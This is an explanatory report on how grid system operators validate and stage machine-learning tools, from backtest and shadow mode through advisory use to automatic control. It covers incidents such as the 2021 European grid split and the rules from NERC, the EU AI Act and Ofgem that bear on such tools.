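# Introducing AI into electricity grid control: shadow-mode validation, manual intervention and staged deployment

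## How a grid control room works and where AI enters it

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar plants to the local networks that supply homes and businesses. The system operator keeps supply matched to demand from one second to the next, and the people on shift in its control room are called operators. The system operator must also keep every line and transformer within its limits, because protection devices disconnect overloaded equipment, and its load then moves onto the equipment that remains. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the system operator for more than 27 million customers and about 1,250 generating units, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its review of where the technology might help it.

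System operators are now adding machine-learned tools to this work. These programs derive forecasts, recommendations or control actions from data instead of from hand-written rules. Operators usually introduce them in steps, starting with tests on past data and sometimes ending with a tool that acts on the grid by itself.

### What operators do over a day

The work starts the day before, when forecasters estimate demand, wind output and solar output for each hour. They subtract wind and solar output from demand to get net load, the amount that all the other plants must supply. The errors are large in absolute terms. ERCOT aims to keep the average error of its day-ahead net-load forecast under 4,000 MW, roughly the output of four big nuclear reactors, and ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) shows that it was still meeting that target in May.

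Operators hold spare capacity, called reserve, because forecasts miss and plants fail. They need enough to keep an ordinary forecast error from causing a shortage, but if they hold too much, customers pay for idle plants. In *System Operations Update*, Woodfin (2026) told ERCOT's board that the grid operator had called on offline reserve plants four times in November and December 2025, each time because it needed more output within 30 minutes. The largest call brought on about 1,500 MW for just under an hour.

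Operators also check N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) includes the unplanned opening of a circuit breaker as well as the failure of a line or generator. If two identical parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and each now carries 600 MW, neither is overloaded, but the pair fails the N-1 test because losing one line would put 1,200 MW on the other. To pass, each line can carry at most 500 MW.

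Closer to real time, operators dispatch generators, telling them how much to produce, and switch equipment to change how the grid is connected. Lines meet at substations, where each connects to a busbar, a heavy conductor that serves as a common junction. Many substations have two busbars joined by a breaker called the busbar coupler. When the coupler is closed, the two busbars form one electrical node. Opening it splits the substation in half and shifts the flows on the surrounding lines, because power divides among the available paths according to physics and operators can't choose its route. Operators can use this to relieve an overloaded line, but the number of combinations makes it difficult. Even a small test grid can have a very large set of possible switching actions, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out.

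Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, a study for Australia's science agency, describes three modes of work for control room operators: making sense of what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting, which includes phone calls and logging as well as switching. He argues that the first mode has become harder because the volume of data is growing while the number of people in the room stays about the same, and operators struggle to tell what has happened and why.

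### The software they already have

Operators do most of this through the energy management system (EMS). NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, defines the system's main parts in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021).

- **SCADA** (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers measurements from remote equipment and carries commands back to it.
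- **The state estimator** combines those measurements with a model of the network and calculates the voltage at every node, which gives the other programs one consistent picture to work from.
- **Real-time contingency analysis** takes that picture, simulates specified losses and predicts the conditions that would follow. This is the N-1 check in software.
- **Automatic generation control** adjusts the output of many generators as frequency and flows change.

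Control rooms have long used automatic controllers that make adjustments without anyone approving each one, but controllers whose behaviour comes from training data are new.

Each program depends on the ones before it and on the network model. An incident in Croatia shows what happens when the model leaves out a component. HOPS, the Croatian system operator, had entered the two busbars of its Ernestinovo substation as a single node in the model it supplied for Europe's shared security calculations, so the automatic analysis could not include the coupler between them. On 8 January 2021 that coupler carried a very high flow. According to *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, alarms went off from noon onwards. The operators judged the situation stable, mainly because their simulations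 forecast no overload. After 14:00 the flow rose past the forecast, and they were still discussing remedies when the coupler tripped.

### Where machine learning is in use, and where it is new

Forecasting is the established use. A working group of CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRÉ is an international association of power engineers. From the survey, a questionnaire and published cases the group picked five uses by maturity and interest:

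- forecasting of renewable output
- dynamic security assessment (whether the grid would stay stable through a disturbance)
- alarm management
- visual inspection of equipment
- congestion management

The survey is nearly four years old, so it says little about language models.

ERCOT's tools are a more current example of what "in use" means. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and another forecasts the demand of large flexible loads such as cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT describes an ensemble that averages seven models, most of them built from decision trees, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. The forecasts are for two hours, a day and a week ahead. Woodfin reports that operators have used them for general awareness since June 2025 while tuning continues, though he classes the cryptocurrency model as statistical and only the battery model as machine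 learning. This distinction is blurry in practice, so the number of "AI tools" at any system operator depends on how the person counting defines AI.

A third ERCOT tool, in development in 2025, looks for errors in the data that feed its real-time market. The existing rule-based check is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT also lists other possible uses of AI, with a preliminary estimate of the benefit of each. These include forecasting forced outages, warning of weather in which the net-load forecast is likely to fail, tracing the source of oscillations, and calculating the cheapest secure dispatch faster. Outside ERCOT, Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the regional reliability body Texas RE, names load forecasting and dynamic line rating, which estimates how much a line can carry in present conditions.

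Using AI to recommend switching is newer. RTE, the French system operator, and its partners set up the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which programs control a simulated grid. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) traces the methods that followed, from agents that imitate good solutions or learn by trial and error to a 2026 design that joins a language model to a learned controller with safety constraints. Such controllers do well on the benchmarks. TenneT, the Dutch and German system operator, has brought a tool into the control room that recommends switching to its operators.

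The use of AI in reserve sizing is at a similar stage. ERCOT calculates its reserve needs once a year and acknowledges that the result can fall short in stressed conditions. It lists a machine-learning forecast of those needs as a possibility, while Great Britain's system operator has already run one alongside its existing method. Voltage control is at an earlier stage. ERCOT's review mentions it as a possible use of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in the wider industry, but does not list it as a candidate for ERCOT itself.

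Text assistants have advanced fastest since the CIGRÉ survey. Kelly's team built two prototypes with the Australian market operator AEMO, one that groups alarms into incidents and one that answers typed questions about a synthetic alarm log. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented an alarm assistant from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs on local computers, without the cloud. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into calls to simulation software and summarise the results. These tools help people monitor or study the grid, but none of them switches equipment.

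### Four stages, and one recommendation through all of them

A cautious deployment passes through four stages, though companies use different terms for them and NERC has its own classification of AI tools. In a **backtest**, engineers run the tool on past data and score its output against what happened or what operators decided at the time. In **shadow mode**, the tool runs on live data and engineers record its outputs, which do not affect the grid. In **advisory mode**, operators see the tool's recommendations and decide whether to carry them out. In **automatic mode**, also called closed loop, the control system carries out the tool's output within set limits, without an operator approving each action. To move from one stage to the next, the tool must meet acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions that the system operator fixes in advance.

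In a hypothetical case, a line is at 96% of its thermal limit on a windy afternoon and the flow is still rising. The tool recommends opening the busbar coupler at a nearby substation, and estimates that this will reduce the line's loading to 85%.

In the backtest, that afternoon is a record from last spring. Nobody opened the coupler then, so the archive doesn't contain the result of opening it. An engineer has to run the action through a power-flow simulator, then repeat the calculation with each element lost in turn. A bad recommendation at this stage wastes some of the engineer's time. A flawed simulator does more harm, because a network model without the coupler, like the one HOPS supplied, would produce a meaningless score that might still advance the tool to the next stage.

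In shadow mode, the tool runs on live grid conditions. It logs its recommendation without showing it to the operator, who relieves the line in the usual way by telling a generator to reduce its output. The tool can't endanger the grid because only the operator's action takes effect, but this also means engineers again have only a simulation of what the tool's action would have done. The risk at this stage is that the results give them false confidence in the tool.

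In advisory mode, the tool's recommendation appears on the operator's screen. The operator runs contingency analysis on it, perhaps calls the neighbouring control room, and then either opens the coupler or overrides the tool by rejecting or changing the recommendation. An error reaches the grid only if the operator accepts it. Even catching one takes a few minutes, though, when time may be short.

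A mistaken recommendation can have serious consequences, as a 2006 case showed in which people made the recommendation themselves. On 4 November, operators at the German company E.ON Netz faced a heavily loaded line. They estimated, without a simulation, that coupling a busbar would cut the current by 80 amperes, but the current rose, according to EPRG (2024), Cambridge's energy policy research group. They had also overlooked that the protection devices at the two ends of the line had different settings, according to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of continental system operators. The grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households had their supply disrupted. UCTE afterwards recommended that operators prepare remedial actions and check them regularly by numerical simulation.

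In automatic mode, the coupler opens as soon as the software has computed the action, and the operator learns of it afterwards. To override the tool, the operator must stop it or reverse what it did. Limits on the tool therefore have to protect against errors. For example, it might act only at listed substations, only when contingency analysis passes, and only within its tested range, the conditions under which engineers have validated it. Outside these limits a fallback takes over, usually the incumbent method, meaning the calculation or human practice the tool was meant to supplement or replace. An error that gets past the limits can affect the grid before a person can react.

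### Why operators do not simply switch over

That interval can be very short. The Ernestinovo coupler tripped at 14:04:25, a Serbian line followed at 14:04:48.9, and the continental grid had split in two by 14:05:08.6, about 44 seconds after the first trip, according to Modern Power Systems. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) reports that a line trip left one area connected to the rest of the grid at three points, one of them a busbar coupler, and that the next event came within five seconds.

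The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was as fast. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts the first large loss of generation at 12:32:57 and the loss of the alternating-current links to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. Voltage was too high. Spain had shunt reactors that could lower it, but operators connected these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and there was no time to connect the rest. The speed of such events is therefore an argument against manual control as well as against untested automatic tools. This does not mean that faster control has to use machine learning, since ENTSO-E (2026) describes its recommended remedies as already technologically deployable.

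The second reason is that dangerous conditions are rare in the data. ERCOT recorded one breach in November 2025 of the limits that guard against cascading failure, and no breach since the start of 2022 lasted more than ten minutes. A model trained on ordinary days has few examples of the conditions it most needs to recognise, and its accuracy score can hide this weakness. In a teaching example from Dziho, a model sorts the nodes of a small distribution grid into normal and at risk. It classified 38 of 45 correctly, an accuracy of 84%, but missed 5 of the 21 nodes at risk. The task was easier than it would be in practice because nearly half the nodes were at risk. If one hour in a thousand is dangerous, a program that always answers "normal" is 99.9% accurate but detects none of the dangerous hours. Choi lists extreme cases absent from training among the main hurdles for AI in grid operation,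 along with confidentiality agreements that restrict access to training data. ERCOT also reports that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access.

Operators also know how often their existing software fails, for how long, and what to do in the meantime, whereas a newly trained model has no such history. NERC counted 220 reported failures of EMS functions between 2018 and 2020, with a median duration of about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Reports fell from 88 to 58 a year, although part of that fall probably reflects a narrower reporting rule that took effect in 2019. Nearly half the failures, 103, were losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis, the same programs an operator would use to check an AI tool's recommendation.

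## Deciding what the tool may do and which rules apply

Before the first test, the system operator has to decide what the AI tool is for, how much authority it has, when control-room operators may rely on it, who may switch it off, and what results would move it to the next stage. It also has to decide what control-room operators should do with the tool's advice while contingency analysis is down. These decisions are harder to make honestly a year into a project, because people have work to defend and already know which criteria the tool would pass.

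The law leaves most decisions about introducing an AI tool to the system operator. The main rules in North America, the EU and Great Britain do not require operators to run a tool in shadow mode before relying on it.

### Choosing the task

PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has been unusually open about its unsuccessful AI projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes six projects, and poor accuracy was rarely the reason they stopped.

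In 2019 PJM formed a machine-learning team of volunteers, who did this work on top of their normal jobs. They tried to forecast net interchange, the power PJM exchanges with neighbouring grids. XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, did exceptionally well on some of the connections, and the team planned to put it into production. But nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining the model, so PJM ended the project.

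Two other projects found unusual patterns that nobody could act on. One looked for odd bids in a market where companies hedge against the cost of grid congestion, after a member had defaulted there. A flagged bid differed from the rest, but that didn't imply bad intent, and PJM had no procedure for handling it. Changes in the market data also kept breaking the dashboards. The other project tracked demand at individual pricing points. Analysts could watch anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area but couldn't tell from them how to respond, and PJM dropped the project.

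PJM's advice after this is to begin with the end in mind. In a control room, that means writing down which decision the tool's output would change, who makes that decision and how long they have. "Recommend a busbar coupler to open when a line approaches its limit" is a task in this sense, but "Show operators unusual conditions" still needs somebody to add what the operators should do about them.

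The company should also check that the task needs AI. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asks companies to compare the benefits and risks of AI with those of conventional technology. PJM faced this choice over the tickets that transmission companies submit for equipment outages. Staff read them to find out when new equipment is about to go live, which is slow and error-prone. Among the algorithms tested for this job, XGBoost gave the best balance of false alarms and misses, but different companies' tickets needed different preparation, and PJM left the job with people. The preparation is probably less of a problem now, since a current language model could read tickets in many formats. Staffing would still be a problem, because even a better model needs someone to look after it.

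Walter and colleagues list five needs that a company should meet before it starts: skills, a clear purpose, good data, upkeep of the models after deployment, and security. To build skills, PJM opened an online academy in 2023. By the time of the paper, more than 333 employees had spent nearly 4,000 hours there, or about 12 hours each. That is enough time to learn to read a model's output critically, but hardly enough to learn to maintain a model. The security requirement limits PJM to vendors that can show they would keep confidential grid data safe.

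PJM also suggests starting with small tools that save staff time. Its example is a chatbot that searches its public manuals and tariff, which a group of employees tested for several months with good though imperfect results. Such tools are a low-risk way to gain experience, but success with them is weak evidence that a company is ready for a tool that recommends switching, because a wrong answer about a manual usually wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

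### Setting the level of authority

In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC distinguishes three modes. In decision support, the tool supplies information and the operator decides what to do. In co-pilot mode, the tool proposes an action and the operator approves it. In active control, the tool itself acts on the grid. Decision support and co-pilot are advisory modes, while active control is automatic mode.

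NERC warns that a habit of clicking "OK" can in effect change the tool's operating mode. An operator who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may approve the next one without reading it. The tool is then controlling the grid, although it is officially still a co-pilot and nobody authorized or tested it for that role. The company should therefore ask at the outset what would happen if operators accepted every recommendation. If the result would be unacceptable, the company needs automatic checks that work even when operators aren't paying attention.

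NERC holds that the operator should have the final say, and PJM leans the same way. During a 2022 derecho (a fast-moving line of severe thunderstorms), PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers as a precaution against cascading outages. PJM's researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed when several constraints bind at once, and uses machine learning to suggest which local feeders to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but according to Walter and colleagues, an internal discussion suggested that operators would still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

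In an event as fast as the Iberian blackout, operators have no time to verify each action. They can have the final say only if they agree to the tool's limits beforehand, can see what it is doing and can stop it. A company that plans for automatic mode should write down which of these powers its operators will have, because "human in the loop" could describe almost any arrangement.

Network design can enforce a tool's level of authority more reliably than a written procedure can. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses a standard model that divides industrial networks into levels. Levels 0 to 3 cover everything from sensors and local controllers to site-wide supervision, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically run in the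 lower levels and language models in the business levels, potentially using data exported from the lower ones. If a tool runs on the business network and the link only carries data out of the control network, a fault in the tool can't open a breaker.

### Tested range, fallback and off switch

Engineers should write the tested range as conditions that a program can check before each use. For the coupler tool, the conditions might be that the substation is one of twelve listed, no more than two lines are out of service, wind output is no higher than in the test data, and measurements are less than a minute old. If any condition is not met, the tool should withhold its recommendation and show the operator why.

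Limits on single inputs will miss some changes. During the coronavirus restrictions, the weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. Loads at that level were probably already in a forecasting model's historical data, but the relationship between load and the day of the week had changed. Each input could therefore have passed its own check while the forecast went wrong. The tested range has to cover combinations of inputs, and someone has to monitor the forecast errors as well as the inputs.

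The fallback deserves as much scrutiny as the tool. Companies tend to name the existing method as the fallback and assume that it will work when the tool does not. But sometimes both depend on the same state estimator and fail together. The existing method also has its own tested range, even if nobody has written it down. PJM's load-shedding tools and procedures suit the usual problem of one contingency and one constraint, but in the 2022 storm PJM had 16 transmission outages, ten contingencies and several constraints. A storm like that would probably push both an AI tool and its fallback outside their tested ranges. For those conditions, the fallback may have to be a cruder action, such as reducing flows by a fixed margin.

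The company also needs a rule for when the fallback takes over. PJM notes that models often lose accuracy gradually, which makes it hard to tell when to retrain them or go back to another system. It's easier to agree on an error threshold before deployment than while the model is slowly getting worse.

Operators on shift should be able to switch the tool off without asking anyone. Restarting it can require a named engineer who has found the cause, for instance. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless stop usually reduces efficiency somewhat, while a delay in stopping could interrupt supply. The plan should also specify whether a tool switched off partway through a sequence of operations finishes the sequence, reverses it or freezes. Moving a line from one busbar to another takes several operations, and stopping halfway could leave the substation in a configuration that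 nobody has checked.

### Acceptance criteria for each stage

Each acceptance criterion needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a definition of which data count, and a person to judge the result. That person should come from outside the team that built the tool, in line with Ofgem's request for "robust independent challenge" in AI governance generally. The plan should also say what happens if the tool misses a threshold, since the team will otherwise be tempted to call it a near miss and carry on.

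The criteria for the coupler tool might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and statistical analysis would have to determine how much data is enough to show that a tool meets them.

| To enter | Example criteria |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | In simulation on a past year, every recommended action passes the N-1 check. The tool relieves at least 95% of the overloads that operators relieved. |
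| Advisory mode | On live data, the tool answers within one minute in 99% of cases and withholds its advice whenever conditions leave the tested range. The trial includes an agreed number of hours with heavy flows. |
| Automatic mode | No recommendation in the agreed period would have breached a limit if the operator had accepted it unread. In drills, every shift has stopped the tool and worked from the fallback. |

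The condition about unread recommendations follows from NERC's warning. In advisory mode, operators catch some of the tool's mistakes, so a record of what happened on the grid makes the tool look safer than it is. Engineers have to score the tool's recommendations, including those operators rejected, rather than what happened on the grid.

The criteria should cover people and data as well as accuracy. Based on PJM's experience, they should include a named owner with time in their job for the model, and a check that the data feeds will keep the same format. Some projects that otherwise worked were hampered or ended because they lacked these.

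### What kinds of rule there are

A law is binding because a legislature or another body with legal power made it, and courts or regulators can penalise a breach. An enforceable standard is a technical rule that a specialist body writes and a law makes mandatory. Guidance sets out what a regulator or agency considers good practice. A company can depart from guidance but may have to explain why if something goes wrong. Voluntary practice is what companies choose to do, following their own procedures or industry advice such as the CIGRÉ working group's brochure for system operators.

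Staged deployment is mostly voluntary. NERC's white paper is guidance, which is easy to confuse with the enforceable standards that NERC also writes.

### North America: standards that never mention AI

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States under the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards that matter most for a control-room tool apply to tasks and people, whatever software a company uses. (In NERC's vocabulary a "System Operator" is the person at the desk, and the companies have names such as "Transmission Operator".)

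| Standard | Duty | Consequence for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001, transmission operations | Transmission operators must act to keep their area reliable, directly or through instructions to others. They must ensure a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. Staff on shift must have authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and analysis tools. | The company answers for an action that software chose. Engineers can't take a tool that is part of these functions offline for retraining without the shift's approval. |
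| TOP-010, monitoring and analysis | Companies need procedures for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind those assessments. | A learned model that replaces part of the analysis needs a quality indicator that operators can see. |
| PER-003, credentials | People with a valid NERC certificate must staff the real-time positions that affect reliability. | Software can't fill such a position. |
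| PER-005, training | Companies must verify within six months that operators can perform a new or changed reliability task. | Working with a recommendation tool may count as a changed task. |
| EOP-008, loss of the control centre | The backup must not depend on the primary centre. The plan must bring it into full operation within two hours, and companies must test it every year. | If operators need the tool to meet other standards, the backup needs the tool too, or a working substitute. |
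| CIP-010, change management | For the most critical control systems, companies must test changes before production to confirm that security controls still work. | The test covers cyber security. A tool could pass it and give terrible advice. |

TOP-001 comes closest to regulating the quality of a tool's output. NERC defines a real-time assessment as an evaluation of conditions now and after possible contingencies, and lists inputs it must reflect, including load, generation, outages and equipment ratings. The definition doesn't prescribe a calculation method, so a company could in principle use a neural network that approximates contingency analysis in a fraction of the time, as long as the model reflects those inputs. The company would then have to defend the model's quality under TOP-010, using criteria it had written itself.

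Whether CIP-010 and the other cyber security standards apply to a tool depends partly on whether its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A program that opens breakers plainly meets this test. A day-ahead forecast on a separate server probably doesn't, although a bad one could leave the grid short of reserve the next day. The company should classify the tool early, because the classification affects who may have access to it, how engineers update it and whether a vendor can host it.

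The six-month limit in PER-005 is too long for a tool that recommends switching, because operators could use the tool for months before anyone verified that they were competent with it. A cautious company would complete the verification before advisory mode begins and make it an acceptance criterion.

These standards do not require a backtest or shadow period for an AI model, and they set no accuracy threshold. However, a company breaks the standard if an untested tool causes it to miss an assessment or exceed a limit for too long. A careful trial is one way to avoid that.

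### The European Union: a law that starts to bite in December 2027

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these by use, and they include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity.

Which rules apply depends largely on whether the tool is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. That definition could cover much control-room software, but recital 55 narrows it. Recitals are part of the preamble and guide interpretation without creating duties. For critical infrastructure, recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical integrity or people's health and safety but "are not necessary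 in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

On this reading, a demand forecast is probably not a safety component, because the grid can't run without one and it protects equipment only indirectly. A tool that opens couplers to keep lines from overheating is harder to classify. The company could argue that the tool only manages congestion and that the protection devices protect the equipment. It is a little odd that a tool the whole system depends on may be exempt from duties that apply to a more peripheral one. A company that intends to let software switch equipment automatically would be prudent to plan for high-risk status.

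Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. An assistant that sorts alarms into groups might qualify, though less easily if operators stop looking at the original list. The provider has to document why it considers the system exempt before the system enters service.

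For a high-risk system, Article 9 of the Act requires testing before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. In effect, this makes acceptance criteria a legal requirement. The article sets no minimum length for the tests and does not require live data, so it does not require a shadow period.

Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they enter service, under a plan that the national authority approves. These tests can last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. It is debatable whether this covers a shadow run, in which the tool's output affects nobody, so a company that wants to test its tool through all four seasons should ask the authority before it starts.

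Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. A system operator that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

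These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026) gives the same date for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Most grid software would fall under the earlier date. The official database, EUR-Lex, lists both the 2024 Act and the 2026 regulation as in force. Companies need to read them together because articles quoted from the original text may have changed.

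Until then, European system operators must still follow the electricity rules. The EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation is a binding regulation despite its name. It requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC's assessments, and requires the people who run the grid in real time to be certified. Like the NERC standards, it applies whether or not the software learns from data.

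### Great Britain: guidance on top of licence conditions

Ofgem published the second version of its guidance on 13 May 2026 and describes it as good practice that it encourages the sector to adopt. The binding duties are in the companies' licences and in general law, such as health and safety law. Ofgem considers this framework adequate for AI for now but has not ruled out changing it.

Ofgem's guidance assumes that engineers can neither fully test nor completely explain an AI system, whereas they may be able to do both with conventional software. This overstates the difference, since conventional control-room software often fails too. But Ofgem draws a useful conclusion from it, which is that if nobody can establish how reliable the AI component is, most of the reliability has to come from the people, limits and independent checks around it. Ofgem suggests monitoring the component with something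 built differently, such as a second AI model, a digital twin (a running simulation of the real system) or a conventional protection system.

Ofgem warns that AI controlling physical equipment could cause inappropriate shutdowns, which could cascade. It asks companies to consider how a failure would affect the wider system, to add guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, and to train overseers to recognise a malfunction and intervene. It recommends human oversight from the earliest stage, and asks companies to plan for operators who distrust the tool or trust it too much. It also lists the loss of operators' skills as a possible unintended consequence.

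Ofgem says companies should test in a "proportionate" way, but its recommended practices don't specify an error rate, a trial length, the conditions to cover or a shadow period. Ofgem argues that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. That is a fair argument against detailed rules for models, but it is less convincing for a tool that could cut off a city's power, because a regulator could require a live trial without specifying anything about the model inside.

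Ofgem also runs an AI Reg Lab, in which companies can explore how the rules apply to an unusual use of AI. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary of its findings for meter operators, reports that higher-risk applications should have more validation and human oversight, and that companies should judge the outcomes of decisions as well as the model's performance. Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox, where companies could test systems under supervision before using them live. This would be closer to an official trial stage than anything in the guidance, but companies would not have to use it before deploying a system.

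### Security agencies' advice on industrial systems

CISA and its partners, nine agencies in all from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their joint guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers operational technology (the computers that monitor and control physical equipment) in all critical infrastructure and creates no new legal duties. The agencies ask owners to understand AI, assess whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

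Its list of risks is more useful for planning than these principles, because each risk affects a decision the company must make before testing. CISA and its partners warn that a change in the physical process can make a model less accurate, so the tested range should specify which grid changes trigger revalidation, such as a new line or a large new data centre. False alarms from an AI tool can distract operators and cause further errors, so the acceptance criteria should limit false alarms as well as missed events. Operators who rely on the tool may lose the skill to work without it, which would make manual control an unreliable fallback.

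The agencies also note that a regulator may require an audit trail of the tool's decisions, even though a learned model makes one difficult to produce. A company can at least store the inputs, the model version, the output and the operator's response for each decision. It has to decide to do so before the trial, because it can't reconstruct those records later.

PJM's list of security risks also includes attacks on the training data, which an intruder could alter to make the model less accurate. A backtest on the same corrupted data might not reveal the problem. This is a reason to control access to the historical archive as strictly as access to the live system.

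### New York asks what its utilities are using

Regulators have had little information about which AI tools utilities run. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to order the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year. The first reports were due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the requirement as an audit covering gas, water and electric utilities.

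The commission's vote started an inventory, which is less than the word "audit" suggests. Officials want to know how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI, and will use the answers to judge what future regulation is needed. The commission issued no findings with the vote about whether any tool was accurate, safe or properly tested. It acknowledged that some investor-owned utilities already use AI and that customers may benefit in some cases. One official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of such systems a new category of risk.

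WXXI News mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI, not control of the transmission grid. A separate body, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's bulk grid under federal regulation, so an order to utilities is unlikely to give a full picture of AI use in the most important control room.

Connecticut may ask for more detail. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state regulator for a similar inquiry in October 2026. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols for its use and the outside vendors involved. A company that had written down its decisions on authority, fallback and acceptance criteria before testing could answer most of those questions from its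 own files.

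## Testing the tool on past data and in simulation

A backtest can test a tool on a year of decisions in a few days, without risk to the grid. It is the cheapest stage, but a tool can do well for reasons that won't apply in the control room. The tool may have received data that nobody had at the time, or the simulator that scored its actions may have been wrong.

### Rebuilding what operators knew

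For each past decision, engineers have to give the tool only the data that operators had at the time. This is difficult because staff have often edited the archived data since then, correcting faulty measurements, filling gaps and replacing forecasts with actual values. Suppose the coupler tool must predict at 14:00 whether a line will be overloaded by 15:00. It should receive the latest wind forecast issued before 14:00. If it receives the wind output measured at 15:00, it will perform better in the backtest than in live use. Engineers can prevent this problem, called leakage, by storing both the time each value describes and the time it became available.

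The test period should also come after the training period. If engineers split the data at random, the tool may train on 14:00 and 14:10 of a windy afternoon and then be tested on 14:05, which mostly measures memorisation. Training on 2022 to 2024 and testing on 2025 is closer to operation, because by 2025 the grid has new solar plants, loads and lines. The developers of Great Britain's reserve model used cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held back for testing and needs the same care with dates. Engineers who keep adjusting the tool until it does well on 2025 have in effect trained it on 2025, so somebody outside the team should withhold the data from a final test period.

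Dangerous hours are rare, so engineers should score the tool separately on difficult conditions, such as several lines out for maintenance, a frozen or missing measurement, an open breaker recorded as closed, or a substation split in an unusual way. Where the archive has too few examples, they can make more by taking data from a real afternoon and removing a line from the grid model or corrupting a measurement. Engineers can use these made-up cases to learn how the tool fails, but not to estimate how often it would.

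*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with clean synthetic data, for which engineers know the right answer, before moving to real data with its gaps and noise. If a tool fails on the clean data, the fault lies in the model or in how the team framed the problem. If it fails only on the real data, better data may be enough to fix it. The paper also recommends keeping the scoring separate from model development, so that the team doesn't shape the test around its own solution. It further advises running a simple model through the whole process first as a baseline. For the coupler tool, the baseline could be a fixed rule such as "open the coupler that relieved this line last time", and a neural network that can't beat this rule isn't worth maintaining.

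### Scoring an action nobody took

Forecasts are easy to score because the weather doesn't depend on them. A tool that recommends actions is harder to score because the archive only records what followed the action operators took. In the coupler example, suppose the operator's instruction to the generator reduced the line's loading from 96% to 90%. Engineers would still have to simulate what would have happened with the coupler open, and the simulator's errors would affect the tool's score.

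Engineers can reduce the effect of simulator errors by simulating the operator's action as well. If the simulator gives 87% for the generator change and the measured result was 90%, it was three points too optimistic, and its figure of 85% for the coupler may be too optimistic as well. Comparing 85% with the measured 90% would make the tool look five points better than the operator, whereas comparing the two simulated results gives a difference of two points. Checking the simulator against measured results works best with actions of the same kind as the tool's, because a simulator can be accurate about generators and wrong about couplers. Engineers should therefore look for past occasions when operators opened a coupler.

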